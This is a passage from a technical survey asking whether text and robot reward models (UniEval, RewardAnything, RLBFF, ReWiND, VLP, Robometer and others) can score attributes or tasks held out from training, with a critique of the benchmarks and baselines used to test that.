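which is about 72% here. If $w_3$ starts at unrelated values of a similar size, the figure is about 63%. An accuracy well above 50% on a new attribute is therefore possible without any knowledge of what sets that attribute apart. A familiar attribute that has a correlation of 0.8 with the new one would be enough for 80%.

Training on more attributes narrows the gap. If an embedding has 768 numbers, as in the walking-robot study by Guan and colleagues, two attributes fix two directions in the embedding space and leave 766 open. Over a thousand descriptions could cover every direction, but near-synonyms add little, and estimates for a direction that appears in only a few labels will be noisy. Even with full coverage, the score for a new description is only a weighted sum of the scores for familiar ones, which is wrong if meanings don't combine that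 way. For example, "contains repetition" and "avoids repetition" may have similar embeddings because they share a word and a topic, but their scores should be opposites.

The trajectory's vector may also lack the information needed to score a new attribute, as with any separate encoder. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests the internal representations of text reward models on six dimensions of preference and concludes that the models often capture several of these dimensions poorly.

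### What pretraining may add

Pretraining on text can help in this illustration by giving "quietness" an embedding close to those of related words. It can help much more when developers start from a whole language model and adjust its weights, because none of the weights then start at random. The language model was trained on many passages in which people call a text concise, sarcastic or hard to follow, and it can often judge these qualities before any reward training. This is like starting $w_3$ at a useful value.

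Reward training might teach the model the general skill of judging whichever attribute the description names, while its knowledge of each attribute comes from pretraining. Training on a narrow set of attributes might also make the model worse at judging others. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to test the same language model before and after reward training.

### What counts as a held-out attribute

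A held-out attribute has no training labels under any wording. "Brevity" and "long-windedness" are not new to a model trained on "conciseness", so researchers also have to remove attributes closely related to the test attribute from the training data. The robot study *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) did this for tasks by keeping every variant of a button-pressing task out of training, though it tested only the standard version.

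The source of the labels matters too. If the same language model labels both the training and the test data, a reward model can do well by learning that labeller's habits. And a high score on a new attribute means little without something to compare it with:

| Comparison | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| The same language model before reward training | Reward training added nothing for this attribute |
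| A reward model that receives no description | Overall quality is enough to order the test pairs |
| The trained model's score for the closest familiar attribute | The new attribute is too similar to a familiar one to test transfer |

### UniEval and an unseen question about dialogue

*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of a text scorer on an attribute absent from its training. The scorer, UniEval, turns each attribute into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It ranks responses in the same order as the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

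UniEval starts from T5-large, a language model with fewer than a billion parameters. It first trains on about 185,000 general yes-or-no questions, such as whether one statement follows from another. It then trains on 30,000 examples for each attribute, half good and half bad. No person labelled these examples. The good ones are texts from existing data sets, and the bad ones are copies damaged by simple rules. For instance, a rule makes a summary less fluent by repeating, deleting or shuffling some of its words.

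Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval to score dialogue on coherence, naturalness, groundedness (whether a reply uses the supplied facts) and engagingness. They then tested it on an unseen attribute, understandability, by asking "Is this an understandable response in the dialogue?" and measuring the Spearman correlation between its scores and human ratings. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. UniEval reached 0.468, not far below its correlations on the four trained attributes, which ranged from 0.514 to 0.613. The best correlation on understandability from USR, an earlier dialogue evaluator, was 0.327.

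The human ratings strengthen this test, because UniEval can't have learned the raters' habits from examples made by rules. The attribute is less convincing as a new one, since a natural and coherent reply will usually be understandable. Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one attribute each and tested them on the others, which gives an idea of how large such overlap can be. The table shows the Spearman correlations with human ratings.

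| Trained only on | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.235 |
| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

A scorer trained only on coherence reaches 0.468 on naturalness, the same as UniEval's result on understandability. A scorer trained only on groundedness reaches only 0.117 on coherence. Transfer in this system therefore depends heavily on the attributes involved, and training on a closely related attribute can give a score of about 0.468. Comparing the understandability ratings with UniEval's own naturalness score would have been more informative than comparing UniEval with USR.

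The results for summaries show how hard it can be to remove an attribute from training. A scorer trained only on relevance had a correlation of 0.543 with human ratings of coherence, almost the same as the 0.546 of a scorer trained on coherence. The scores were close because similar rules produced the training examples for both attributes. One rule made a summary incoherent by replacing one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and the other made it irrelevant by replacing several. Leaving out everything labelled "coherence" would therefore have left very similar examples labelled "relevance".

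Zhong and colleagues also tested the summary version of UniEval on a new kind of text, short sentences about restaurants and hotels generated from structured data. For this test, they also reported results for a model trained on the general yes-or-no questions but not on any attributes. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.255, compared with 0.282 after training on the summary attributes and 0.263 for BARTScore, an existing evaluator. So the model had most of its ability to score the new texts before any attribute training. For the naturalness of the restaurant sentences, attribute training even lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.348 to 0.333. Naturalness was not a new attribute either, because the researchers tested it by asking whether the text was fluent, and the general questions had included whether a sentence was "fluent and linguistically acceptable".

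### RewardAnything and its 50 test principles

UniEval learned four attributes for each type of text. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand for their reward model, RewardAnything, and sorted them into five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. The principles range from clear language without jargon to gentle teasing of the user.

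Each training example contains a principle, a prompt, several responses and a ranking of those responses under the principle. To produce the ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored and ranked every response, and an algorithm looked for the longest ordering that at least a set number of the four models, such as three, supported. This produced about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

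RewardAnything starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. It reads the principle, the prompt and all the responses, writes out some reasoning, gives each response a score from 1 to 5, and ranks them. Training uses a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes 20 different evaluations of the same list of responses.
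2. Each evaluation earns a reward, with a weight of 0.85 on agreement with the four judges and 0.15 on correct formatting.
3. Training makes evaluations that earned more than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The agreement reward depends on how serious a mistake is. If the judges gave three responses scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. An evaluation also gets partial credit for scores close to the judges' scores.

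Because the model receives all the responses together, a response's score can depend on the others in the list. But ranking ten responses takes one call instead of up to 45 pairwise comparisons.

#### The results

To test the model, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called RABench. Ten language models each wrote a response that tried to follow a test principle, and the same four judges ranked the responses. Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The two people agreed on whether a ranking was valid 89% of the time. The final set has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

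| Model | Pairs in the correct order | Connection with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | One of the four judges |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% | Trained on the four judges' rankings |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | One of the four judges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | One of the four judges |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% | None |
| Qwen3-8B, before reward training | 71.3% | None |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% | Trained on the four judges' rankings |

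GPT-4.1, used as a judge without reward training, did slightly better than RewardAnything, but it had helped decide the right answers and is probably a much larger model. The fairer comparison is with Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything started from. Reward training raised its accuracy by 10.6 points on principles it had not seen.

Some of this gain may come from learning how the four judges tend to rank responses, whatever the principle. The human check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the two people judged whether a finished ranking was acceptable, and they might accept a ranking they wouldn't have produced themselves. A better check would use rankings that people made without seeing the judges' answers.

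The 67.4% in the last row shows that a reward model can order about two-thirds of this benchmark's pairs by overall quality, without being given the principle. Every response was an attempt to follow the principle, and a more capable language model probably wrote a better response under most principles. Only scores above about 67% are therefore useful for measuring whether a model follows principles, and RewardAnything scores about 14 points above that level.

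#### How new the principles were

No principle appears in both the training and test sets, but all 200 come from the same authors and the same five categories. A typical test principle had about 30 training principles from its own category, so one about plain wording, for example, could easily have been similar to one used in training. RewardAnything's accuracy was similar in every category, from 81.1% for structure to 84.2% for content, as one would expect if every test principle resembled some of the training principles. Training on four categories and testing on the fifth would be more demanding, and Yu and colleagues had the data to do it.

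Yu and colleagues' other experiments give some evidence about where the transfer comes from. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the target evaluations, accuracy fell to 62.3%, nine points below that of Qwen3-8B before any reward training. They compare the fine-tuned version to SALMON, an earlier system whose reward model also follows written instructions. They suggest that fine-tuning led the model to memorise its training examples. The result fits the view that a language model already contains a good deal of information about unfamiliar attributes, and that reward training can either improve or impair its use of that information.

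Written reasoning also contributed much of the benefit. RewardAnything scored 73.9% without it at test time, only 2.6 points more than the untrained model. Training on pairs instead of longer lists gave a similar score of 73.2%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how sensitive the model is to small changes in a principle's wording. They found that larger changes matter, even for a familiar attribute. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the model scored 82.5% accuracy when told to consider only correctness. A principle that listed accuracy and detail as goals could do worse than the almost empty "Good responses are preferred."

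### RLBFF and its 1,414 principles

RewardAnything's principles came from its researchers. *RLBFF* instead takes its principles from comments that people wrote about language model responses. The source is a public data set of about 41,000 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments per response, from over 7,000 annotators. The researchers turned the comments into labels as follows:

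1. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles behind each comment. For each principle it quoted the relevant passage and recorded whether the response satisfied the principle: yes, no or partially.
2. The researchers removed principles whose quoted passage didn't match the comment, and those marked "partially".
3. They also removed "helpfulness", because in this data set it stood for overall quality.
4. They kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had named a similar one. Two principles counted as similar if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8.

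The agreement rule cut about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000, or about 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions of the same point. These include 1,414 different wordings, and 55% of the labels are a single word, such as "clarity". Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels, and their majority view matched the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

The number of attributes is smaller than 1,414, because the wordings include synonyms. *RLBFF* gives "correctness", "accuracy" and "accuracy of information" as an example of how annotators express similar principles. The agreement rule favours attributes that several people mention independently, so the training data probably contain few labels for unusual ones.

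Each label records whether one response satisfies one principle, so training doesn't need comparisons between responses. The reward is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The researchers trained two models this way. The single-token scorer starts from Llama 3.3 70B and answers in less than a tenth of a second. The reasoning model was trained from Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning and reasons about the principle before it answers, which takes more than ten seconds.

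#### PrincipleBench

*RLBFF* introduces a test set called PrincipleBench, with 487 pairs of responses and seven descriptions. In every pair, one response satisfies the description and the other doesn't, and three human annotators agreed on both judgements. The labels therefore depend less on language models than those in RABench do. But requiring unanimous agreement favours clearer cases, so accuracy on less obvious pairs may be lower.

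The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on ordinary preferences between responses to the same prompts, and it is never given a description.

| Test description | Single-token scorer | Reasoning model | Bradley–Terry model, no description | RewardAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clarity of expression" | 90.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
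| "accuracy of facts" | 89.4 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 61.7 |
| "alignment with prompt" | 94.9 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 62.7 |
| "avoidance of repetition" | 100 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.1 |
| "language compliance" | 87.5 | 100 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| "completeness of essential information" | 92.1 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| "adherence to prompt requirements" | 90.0 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 75.3 |
| All pairs | 91.6 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 73.5 |

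The single-token scorer has the highest overall accuracy, but the Bradley–Terry model, which reads no description, is only 2.1 points behind. The gap is ten pairs out of 487, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could be due to chance. A response that repeats itself or leaves out essential information is usually worse overall, so a model of overall quality will score it lower even without a description.

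PrincipleBench also provides very little evidence about held-out attributes, and *RLBFF* doesn't claim that its seven attributes were new. "Clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" are the most common words in the training principles. The single-token scorer was perfect on "avoidance of repetition", a description that appears verbatim in the training data. The test therefore covers new responses, with some rewordings of familiar attributes.

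The PrincipleBench results do not include an untrained LLM judge. Llama 3.3 70B could have answered the same yes-or-no questions before training, and without that score we cannot know how much of the 91.6% comes from the 33,000 labels.

#### Why the reasoning model did worse

The reasoning model scored 83.8%, almost eight points below the single-token scorer. *RLBFF* suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity. However, the reasoning model was also less accurate on "accuracy of facts", where a focus on correctness should have helped. It also started from a different language model with fewer than half as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning model did better than the single-token scorer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that mostly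 concern correct answers.

RewardAnything's 73.5% is well below its 81.9% on RABench, partly because models that read both responses together had to choose correctly in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% when both orders had to be right. Some of its errors on PrincipleBench may therefore come from the order of the responses rather than a misunderstanding of the principle, though the order effect is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the scores.

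The JudgeBench results also suggest that, under some descriptions, the single-token scorer's score follows overall quality rather than the named attribute. The researchers chose a description for each part of the benchmark, and for reasoning problems they list "ethical compliance", an odd choice for questions with objectively correct answers. The scorer chose the correct answer 74.5% of the time under that description, compared with 69.4% under "accuracy of information". The gap is small enough to be chance, but a scorer that measured only the named attribute should have done much worse under "ethical compliance".

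### Holding out whole families of attributes

Removing a whole family of related attributes from training would test whether they explain much of the apparent transfer. Jia and colleagues came close to this by holding out three groups of criteria, but synonyms of those criteria could have remained in training.

*When Rubrics Change* (2026) tests a cleaner version of the problem on students' critical thinking essays. Human annotators assign each essay a level under several rubrics, each of which defines a criterion in words. A model trains on the labels for some rubrics, then scores essays under a different rubric for which it has only the text. In the easier settings, the model may already have seen the test essays under other rubrics, while in the hardest setting the essays are also new.

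Separating these settings is useful because a model that has learned that an essay is strong under one rubric can guess that it is strong under another. New essays prevent this, but a model can still score general writing quality instead of applying the rubric, since good writers tend to do well on most rubrics. So the comparison with a scorer that receives no rubric is as necessary here as it is for chatbot responses.

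*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes measures that could make such results easier to interpret. It studies reward models trained on a weaker model's labels in one domain of preferences and tested in others. One measure is the reward model's advantage over the weaker model in a new domain. Another also counts any loss in the original domain, since that loss offsets part of the gain.

The same idea works for attributes if the starting language model replaces the weak supervisor. On RABench's test principles, RewardAnything gains 10.6 points, while the version with supervised fine-tuning loses 9.0 points. A full account would also give the change on the 150 training principles, because a large gain there and a small one on the test principles would mean that most of the learning was specific to the training attributes.

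To hold out the repetition family from the *RLBFF* data, a developer would have to delete "avoidance of repetition" and every synonym, then decide whether "conciseness" is close enough to delete as well. The developer could decide by checking whether labels for conciseness predict labels for repetition, since a model can learn the same thing from two attributes with different names, as UniEval did from coherence and relevance.

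The test pairs need to be chosen as carefully as the training data. A reward model given a description of an attribute can do better than a model of overall quality only on pairs that the overall model gets wrong. The Bradley–Terry model got about 51 of the 487 pairs in PrincipleBench wrong, and the percentages imply that only four of those concerned repetition. A convincing test of repetition as a held-out attribute would need hundreds of pairs in which the more repetitive response is better overall.

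## Robot reward models on new tasks and new wordings

Nearly all transfer tests for robot reward models use descriptions of tasks, such as "close the drawer", rather than manner, such as "gently". Relative Behavioral Attributes and Freeform Preference Learning scored manner, but neither reported accuracy on a held-out attribute. The best evidence on transfer for physical behaviour therefore comes from models that judge how well a robot is doing a task.

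Most of these tests use Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does 50 short tasks at a table, such as pressing a button. Many of the tasks come in opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a door. These pairs are useful because both tasks have the same scene, so a model needs the description to tell which movement to reward. But because of them, a "new" task often combines a familiar object with a familiar movement.

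### New wordings

Before researchers trained reward models on many wordings, the choice of words could make a clear difference. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used CLIP without further training to judge whether an agent had reached a goal. When the agent had to open apps on a simulated Android phone, policies did better with descriptive prompts such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" than with "Open Gmail". They suggest this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which usually describe what a picture shows rather than an action. They ran this comparison only on the phone, not on a robot.

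Later models train on several wordings of each task. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small reward model on 24 tasks. It receives two camera images of a single moment and a task description. The pretrained image and text encoders stay fixed, and training adjusts only the network that combines them. In the first three layers of this network, the description $l$ determines a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every feature in the vector $x$:

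$$\gamma(l) \odot x + \beta(l)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Because the description rescales the image features, it can change which of two moments scores higher. The training labels come from Meta-World's hand-written reward functions, which use the exact positions of objects. Each label records which of two moments in the same task has the higher reward, and the loss has the Bradley–Terry form.

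The share of correctly ordered pairs fell by only 0.002 on paraphrases absent from training. Krack and colleagues expected a small change, because the model had trained on several prompts per task and the fixed text encoder already gives paraphrases similar embeddings. The test is also fairly easy, because with 24 tasks, a paraphrase causes trouble only if its embedding is closer to another task's prompts than to those of its own task, or far from all of them.

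Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, ran a harder test by rewording new tasks. Their model takes the video up to each moment and predicts how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. They trained it on five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. They used a language model to write extra instructions for the Meta-World tasks.

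For each of 17 other tasks, the researchers wrote three more instructions by hand, such as "shut the door" for "close the door". They then measured the rank correlation between the model's score and time in a successful demonstration, since progress should rise as the video plays.

| Version of ReWiND | Average correlation | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Without the extra instructions | 0.52 | 0.07 |
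| Without Open X-Embodiment | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Both the extra instructions and the extra robot data helped. The variance of 0.04, which Zhang and colleagues describe as near zero, is a standard deviation of 0.2, so a user could get a correlation of about 0.9 with one wording and 0.5 with another. Low variance isn't enough by itself, since RoboCLIP, an earlier model in the same comparison, had a variance of 0.00 and an average correlation of 0.00.

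### New tasks from familiar parts

Krack and colleagues also kept one task, closing a drawer, out of training. The training tasks included opening a drawer and closing a door, a window and a faucet, so the model had already seen drawers and closing movements. The table includes Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

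| Measure | Opening the drawer (trained) | Closing the drawer (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in the correct order | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Kendall's tau, all trajectories | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kendall's tau, expert trajectories | 0.94 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 0.51 is about what guessing would give. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the random trajectories in the test data, in which the arm's movements aren't directed at the task. Meta-World's reward for closing the drawer stays near zero in these trajectories, but the model's score rises and falls as the arm moves, so the model ranks moments that have nearly equal Meta-World rewards.

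This is partly a problem with the simulator's reward, since a score that changes gradually may be more useful for training. But this explains the Kendall's tau result better than the accuracy result. The researchers' accuracy measure leaves out pairs whose rewards differ by less than 1% of the task's range. If they applied the same rule here, it would have removed most pairs of moments with near-zero reward, so the model did no better than chance even on the remaining pairs.

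The result on expert trajectories is more encouraging. A tau of 0.72 means that the model put about 86% of pairs in the correct order. If it had reused its score for opening the drawer, it would have ranked many of these moments backwards. But some of its success may come from rewarding the gripper for being near the drawer. In one run that the researchers plotted, the score fell as the arm backed away from the drawer and peaked when the arm closed it.

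Random trajectories were difficult to score even on trained tasks, because their rewards differ so little from one moment to the next. This matters for reinforcement learning from scratch, because a policy's first attempts are close to random.

For ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues chose 17 test tasks that each had something in common with a training task. On successful demonstrations of these tasks, the correlation between the model's score and time was 0.79, compared with 1.00 on the training tasks. But a model could reach 1.00 on any video by giving every frame a higher score than the last. When the researchers told the model each frame's position in the video, the correlation on new tasks rose to 0.85, but the model became worse at recognising failure.

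A more useful test is whether the model ranks failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in that order. ReWiND's rank correlation on this test averaged 0.82, against 0.47 for the best earlier model. With three items to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so an average of 0.82 is equivalent to one such swap in about six of the 17 tasks. The figure is rough because the researchers had only two attempts of each kind per task.

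The highest accuracy on new tasks comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, who trained a model on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on the other five:

- pressing a button
- closing a door
- closing a drawer
- closing a faucet
- opening a window

The model, VLP, scores a whole video against a description and is trained on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. For each task, the researchers recorded expert attempts, attempts that stopped halfway and random movement, and assumed quality fell in that order rather than having people label the comparisons. GPT-4V wrote 40 instructions per task.

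On the five held-out tasks, VLP agreed with labels from the simulator's reward on 97.4% of pairs. With a different set of five held-out tasks, it agreed on 97.0%. On ManiSkill2, another simulated benchmark, it agreed on 97.9% after training on eight tasks and testing on three. These figures may overstate how well VLP transfers to new tasks, because many of the test pairs may have been easy to tell apart. The researchers made the pairs by dividing each task's recordings into two clusters and taking clips from both, and R3M, an earlier model with no training on these comparisons, reached 85.0% on the first five tasks.

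### Mismatched descriptions and failed attempts

If every training video shows a success and comes with its own description, a model can predict progress from the video alone. To prevent this, developers also train the model on videos paired with the wrong description. ReWiND's training gives each video a 20% chance of being paired with another task's instruction, in which case the correct score is zero throughout. *Robometer* describes a similar method for pairs of videos. It takes videos of two different tasks, picks one of their instructions at random, and marks the video that matches it as the better one. Either video can be the better one depending on the instruction, so the model has to use the instruction, as it does with reversal pairs for text.

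Liu and colleagues combined three kinds of comparison:

| Videos | Description | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same task | That task | The better attempt wins |
| Attempts at two different tasks | One of the two tasks | The matching video wins, even if it shows random movement and the other shows an expert |
| Two attempts at the same task | A different task | Tie |

Liu and colleagues then removed the comparisons between videos of different tasks from the training data. Accuracy on those comparisons fell from 91.7% to 63.0%, but accuracy on pairs from the same task fell only from 97.4% to 96.2%. They suggest that without these comparisons VLP becomes an ordinary preference model that doesn't use language. If so, the 97.4% is very weak evidence that VLP can interpret new descriptions. A model can often distinguish an expert from an arm moving at random without using the task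 description.

The 91.7% is better evidence, but VLP could get some of it by detecting the named object. Goyal and colleagues guarded against this shortcut when they trained PixL2R. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Video-Language Critic* that, because of this shortcut, ordinary matching scores were a poor guide to whether their model could judge progress. They therefore built 19 test cases in which the robot starts from the same scene and reaches for different objects, only one of which is correct.

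VLP's results with colour words also suggest that it may overlook details. Liu and colleagues replaced correct colours with wrong ones, for example by calling a red button green. Accuracy stayed at 97.0% on pairs from the same task and changed from 91.9% to 91.8% on pairs from different tasks. They treat this as robustness to errors in the instruction, but a model that ignored colour words would produce the same result. Ignoring colour does no harm when the scene has one button, but if it has a red button and a green one, the model might reward the robot for pressing the wrong one.

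Training on failed attempts makes it harder for a reward model to score a video just by whether the right object is present, because the object is there but the robot hasn't done the task. Alakuijala and colleagues created failures by replacing a demonstrator's actions with random ones 70% of the time. They trained their model to match each description to its own video and to give lower scores to other videos, including about 1,300 of these failures.

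Zhang and colleagues created examples of failure without new recordings by playing part of a successful video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, and the video then runs in reverse, the robot appears to drop the cup, so the correct progress score falls. Without this technique, ReWiND's rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Reversed videos can't show some failures, such as a robot knocking over the wrong cup.

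### More data and comparisons between attempts

*Robometer* tests these ideas on a much larger scale, with over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. They include many failed attempts, where the robot's progress at each moment is hard to label. Comparisons avoid this problem because they only require knowing that a successful attempt is better than a failed one.

The comparisons train a separate output that predicts which of two videos is better. The reward comes from the progress scores for a single video, so the comparisons can improve it only through the underlying model that both outputs share.

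The next table shows results on new recordings from six scenes at three institutions. RoboReward is another vision-language model trained to score robot videos, but without comparisons. The last column shows how well each model ranks attempts of different quality.

| Model | Training data | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau for ranking attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | RoboReward's data | 0.88 | 0.50 |
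| Robometer | RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | Over a million trajectories | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| ReWiND | Over a million trajectories | 0.51 | 0.01 |

With the same data, Robometer did slightly better than RoboReward. The comparisons probably contributed, but the two models also predict progress in different ways. The larger data set improved the ranking of attempts much more than the correlation with time. That would fit with the failed attempts having helped, but the larger set also contains more robots, scenes and tasks.

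More data wasn't enough for ReWiND, which ranked attempts no better than chance after training on the same million trajectories. ReWiND keeps its image and text encoders fixed and trains only a small transformer, while Robometer builds on a much larger vision-language model. ReWiND also lacks Robometer's comparisons, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered most.

This test used new scenes, but some of the tasks may not have been new. A million trajectories probably include many similar instructions, so the results are stronger evidence about new trajectories and surroundings than about unfamiliar kinds of task.

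### Policy success on new tasks

An accurate reward model is useful only if a policy can learn from it. Krack and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks, but the reward model had already been trained on all eight, so their experiment did not test policy success on new tasks. The other three Meta-World studies trained policies on tasks new to the reward model.

| Reward model | New tasks | Policy success | Comparison |
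|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | 5 | 71.0% | 62.9% with labels from the simulator's reward |
| ReWiND | 8 | 79% | About 40% with Video-Language Critic |
| Video-Language Critic | 6 | 72% | 41% with only a signal for success |

The rows aren't comparable, because the studies used different tasks and trained their policies differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues chose eight tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably, and retrained Video-Language Critic on their own small set of demonstrations.

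ReWiND and Video-Language Critic also relied on a separate signal for task success, so the learned reward helped the policy succeed but didn't have to detect when it had. In ReWiND's Meta-World experiments, success earned a bonus of 200, which was more than all the progress rewards together, since the progress score was at most about 1 per step for up to 128 steps. Zhang and colleagues considered treating a high enough progress score as success, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks for one threshold to work.

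VLP's results show that more accurate reward labels do not always produce a more successful policy. On the faucet-closing task, VLP's labels agreed with the simulator on every pair, and the policy trained on them succeeded 51.1% of the time. CLIP's labels agreed on only 38% of pairs, yet the resulting policy succeeded 60.2% of the time. The difference in success is within the variation between runs, but a 62-point advantage in accuracy should have produced a visible benefit. The policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, which may have limited how much better labels could help.

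On the button-pressing task, VLP's labels led to a higher success rate than the simulator's labels (90.1% against 72.6%), although the two sets agreed on 93% of pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward doesn't represent this task well. If they are right, agreement with that reward is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Most of these tasks were not new to the reward model. The researchers chose two as familiar tasks, and two more, opening a red bin and putting an orange cup on a red plate, also appear in their list of training tasks. For those two, only the clutter around the bin and the position of the plate were new. Only "put the fruit-colored object in the box" tested a new kind of instruction.

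Alakuijala and colleagues also tested their reward model in a new domain, training it on recordings of real robots from Open X-Embodiment and using it for 25 simulated Meta-World tasks. Average success was 63%, compared with 58% for the success signal alone and 78% for a reward model trained on Meta-World. Each figure has a standard error of three or four points, so the five-point gain over the success signal alone could be due to chance.

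### From tasks to gentleness

The results on rewording probably carry over best to scoring attributes. If a model has learned to score "gently" from several phrases, a pretrained text encoder should help it with "softly", just as it helps a model trained on "close the door" with "shut the door". Words for manner may be harder to substitute, though, because a word such as "carefully" is more ambiguous than "shut" and "close", which nearly always mean the same thing for a door.

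The results on new tasks are much weaker evidence that a model can score held-out attributes. Closing a drawer combines an object and a movement that the model has already seen. The closest equivalent for manner would be to train the model on gentleness labels for drawers and test it on doors. That would test a familiar attribute on new behaviour, not a held-out attribute.

The training methods in these studies can also teach a model to ignore how a task is done. Suppose one robot closes a drawer in ten seconds and another in forty. *Robometer* samples eight frames from each video and, for a complete successful demonstration, assigns progress scores that rise evenly to 1, so both runs get the same targets. It fixes the number of frames to keep the model from using a video's length as a sign of quality. ReWiND and VLP also reduce each video to a fixed number of frames. Rewarding DINO receives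 visual input from only one moment at a time, so it can't measure speed, and it could detect a hard impact only from visible effects such as a displaced object.

Negative examples are also harder to create for manner than for task completion. A video of a robot opening a window is a clear failure at "close the drawer", so a developer can score it zero without watching. But a video that someone labelled "fast" may also be gentle, so giving it a low score for gentleness would often be wrong. VLP's rule that two attempts tie under an unrelated description fails too, because two fast runs can differ greatly in gentleness. Playing a video backwards doesn't create a negative example either, since a drawer that closes slowly and smoothly opens slowly and smoothly in reverse.

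Developers would therefore need real labels for gentleness, either from people or from measurements such as contact force in a simulator. With measured forces, they could label thousands of Meta-World attempts with little effort and test gentleness on new tasks. They could then train without those labels, keeping the ones for speed and smoothness, and check whether the model still scores the gentler of two equally fast runs higher.

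## Scores that mix attributes or shift with the definition

A model shows attribute confusion when its score for one attribute partly depends on another attribute or on overall quality. For example, a model scoring the relevance of a summary may give a higher score if the sentences are smooth. This is harder to notice than a model ignoring its description, because the scores still change when the description changes. Scores can also shift when someone rewords a description without meaning to change the attribute. Most studies of both problems test LLM judges rather than trained reward models.

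### Comparing correlations

Suppose people and a model each rate five summaries for fluency and relevance, from 1 to 5.

| Summary | Human fluency | Human relevance | Model fluency | Model relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Human ratings for fluency and relevance correlate at 0.4, while the model's correlate at 0.8. The model's relevance ratings also correlate more strongly with human fluency ratings (0.8) than with human relevance ratings (0.6). Summary E reads well but misses the article's point, so people give it 2 for relevance, while the model gives it 4.

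A reward model's scores for fluency and relevance should be correlated to some degree, because the two qualities often occur together. Someone who understands an article tends to write a summary that is both clear and relevant, and a garbled sentence may fail to convey the relevant facts. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* similarly assumes that better chatbot responses tend to be better on several attributes at once.

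The human correlation can be misleadingly low, though, because random errors in ratings weaken it. If reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't noise, and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4, so noise in the human ratings could explain the whole gap in the table. Reliabilities this low occur in HelpSteer2, a public data set of rated chatbot responses. *Poolwise* (2026) compares individual annotators with the others who rated the same responses, and reports that the reliability of a single rating ranges from 0.26 for coherence to 0.63 for correctness. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this noise.

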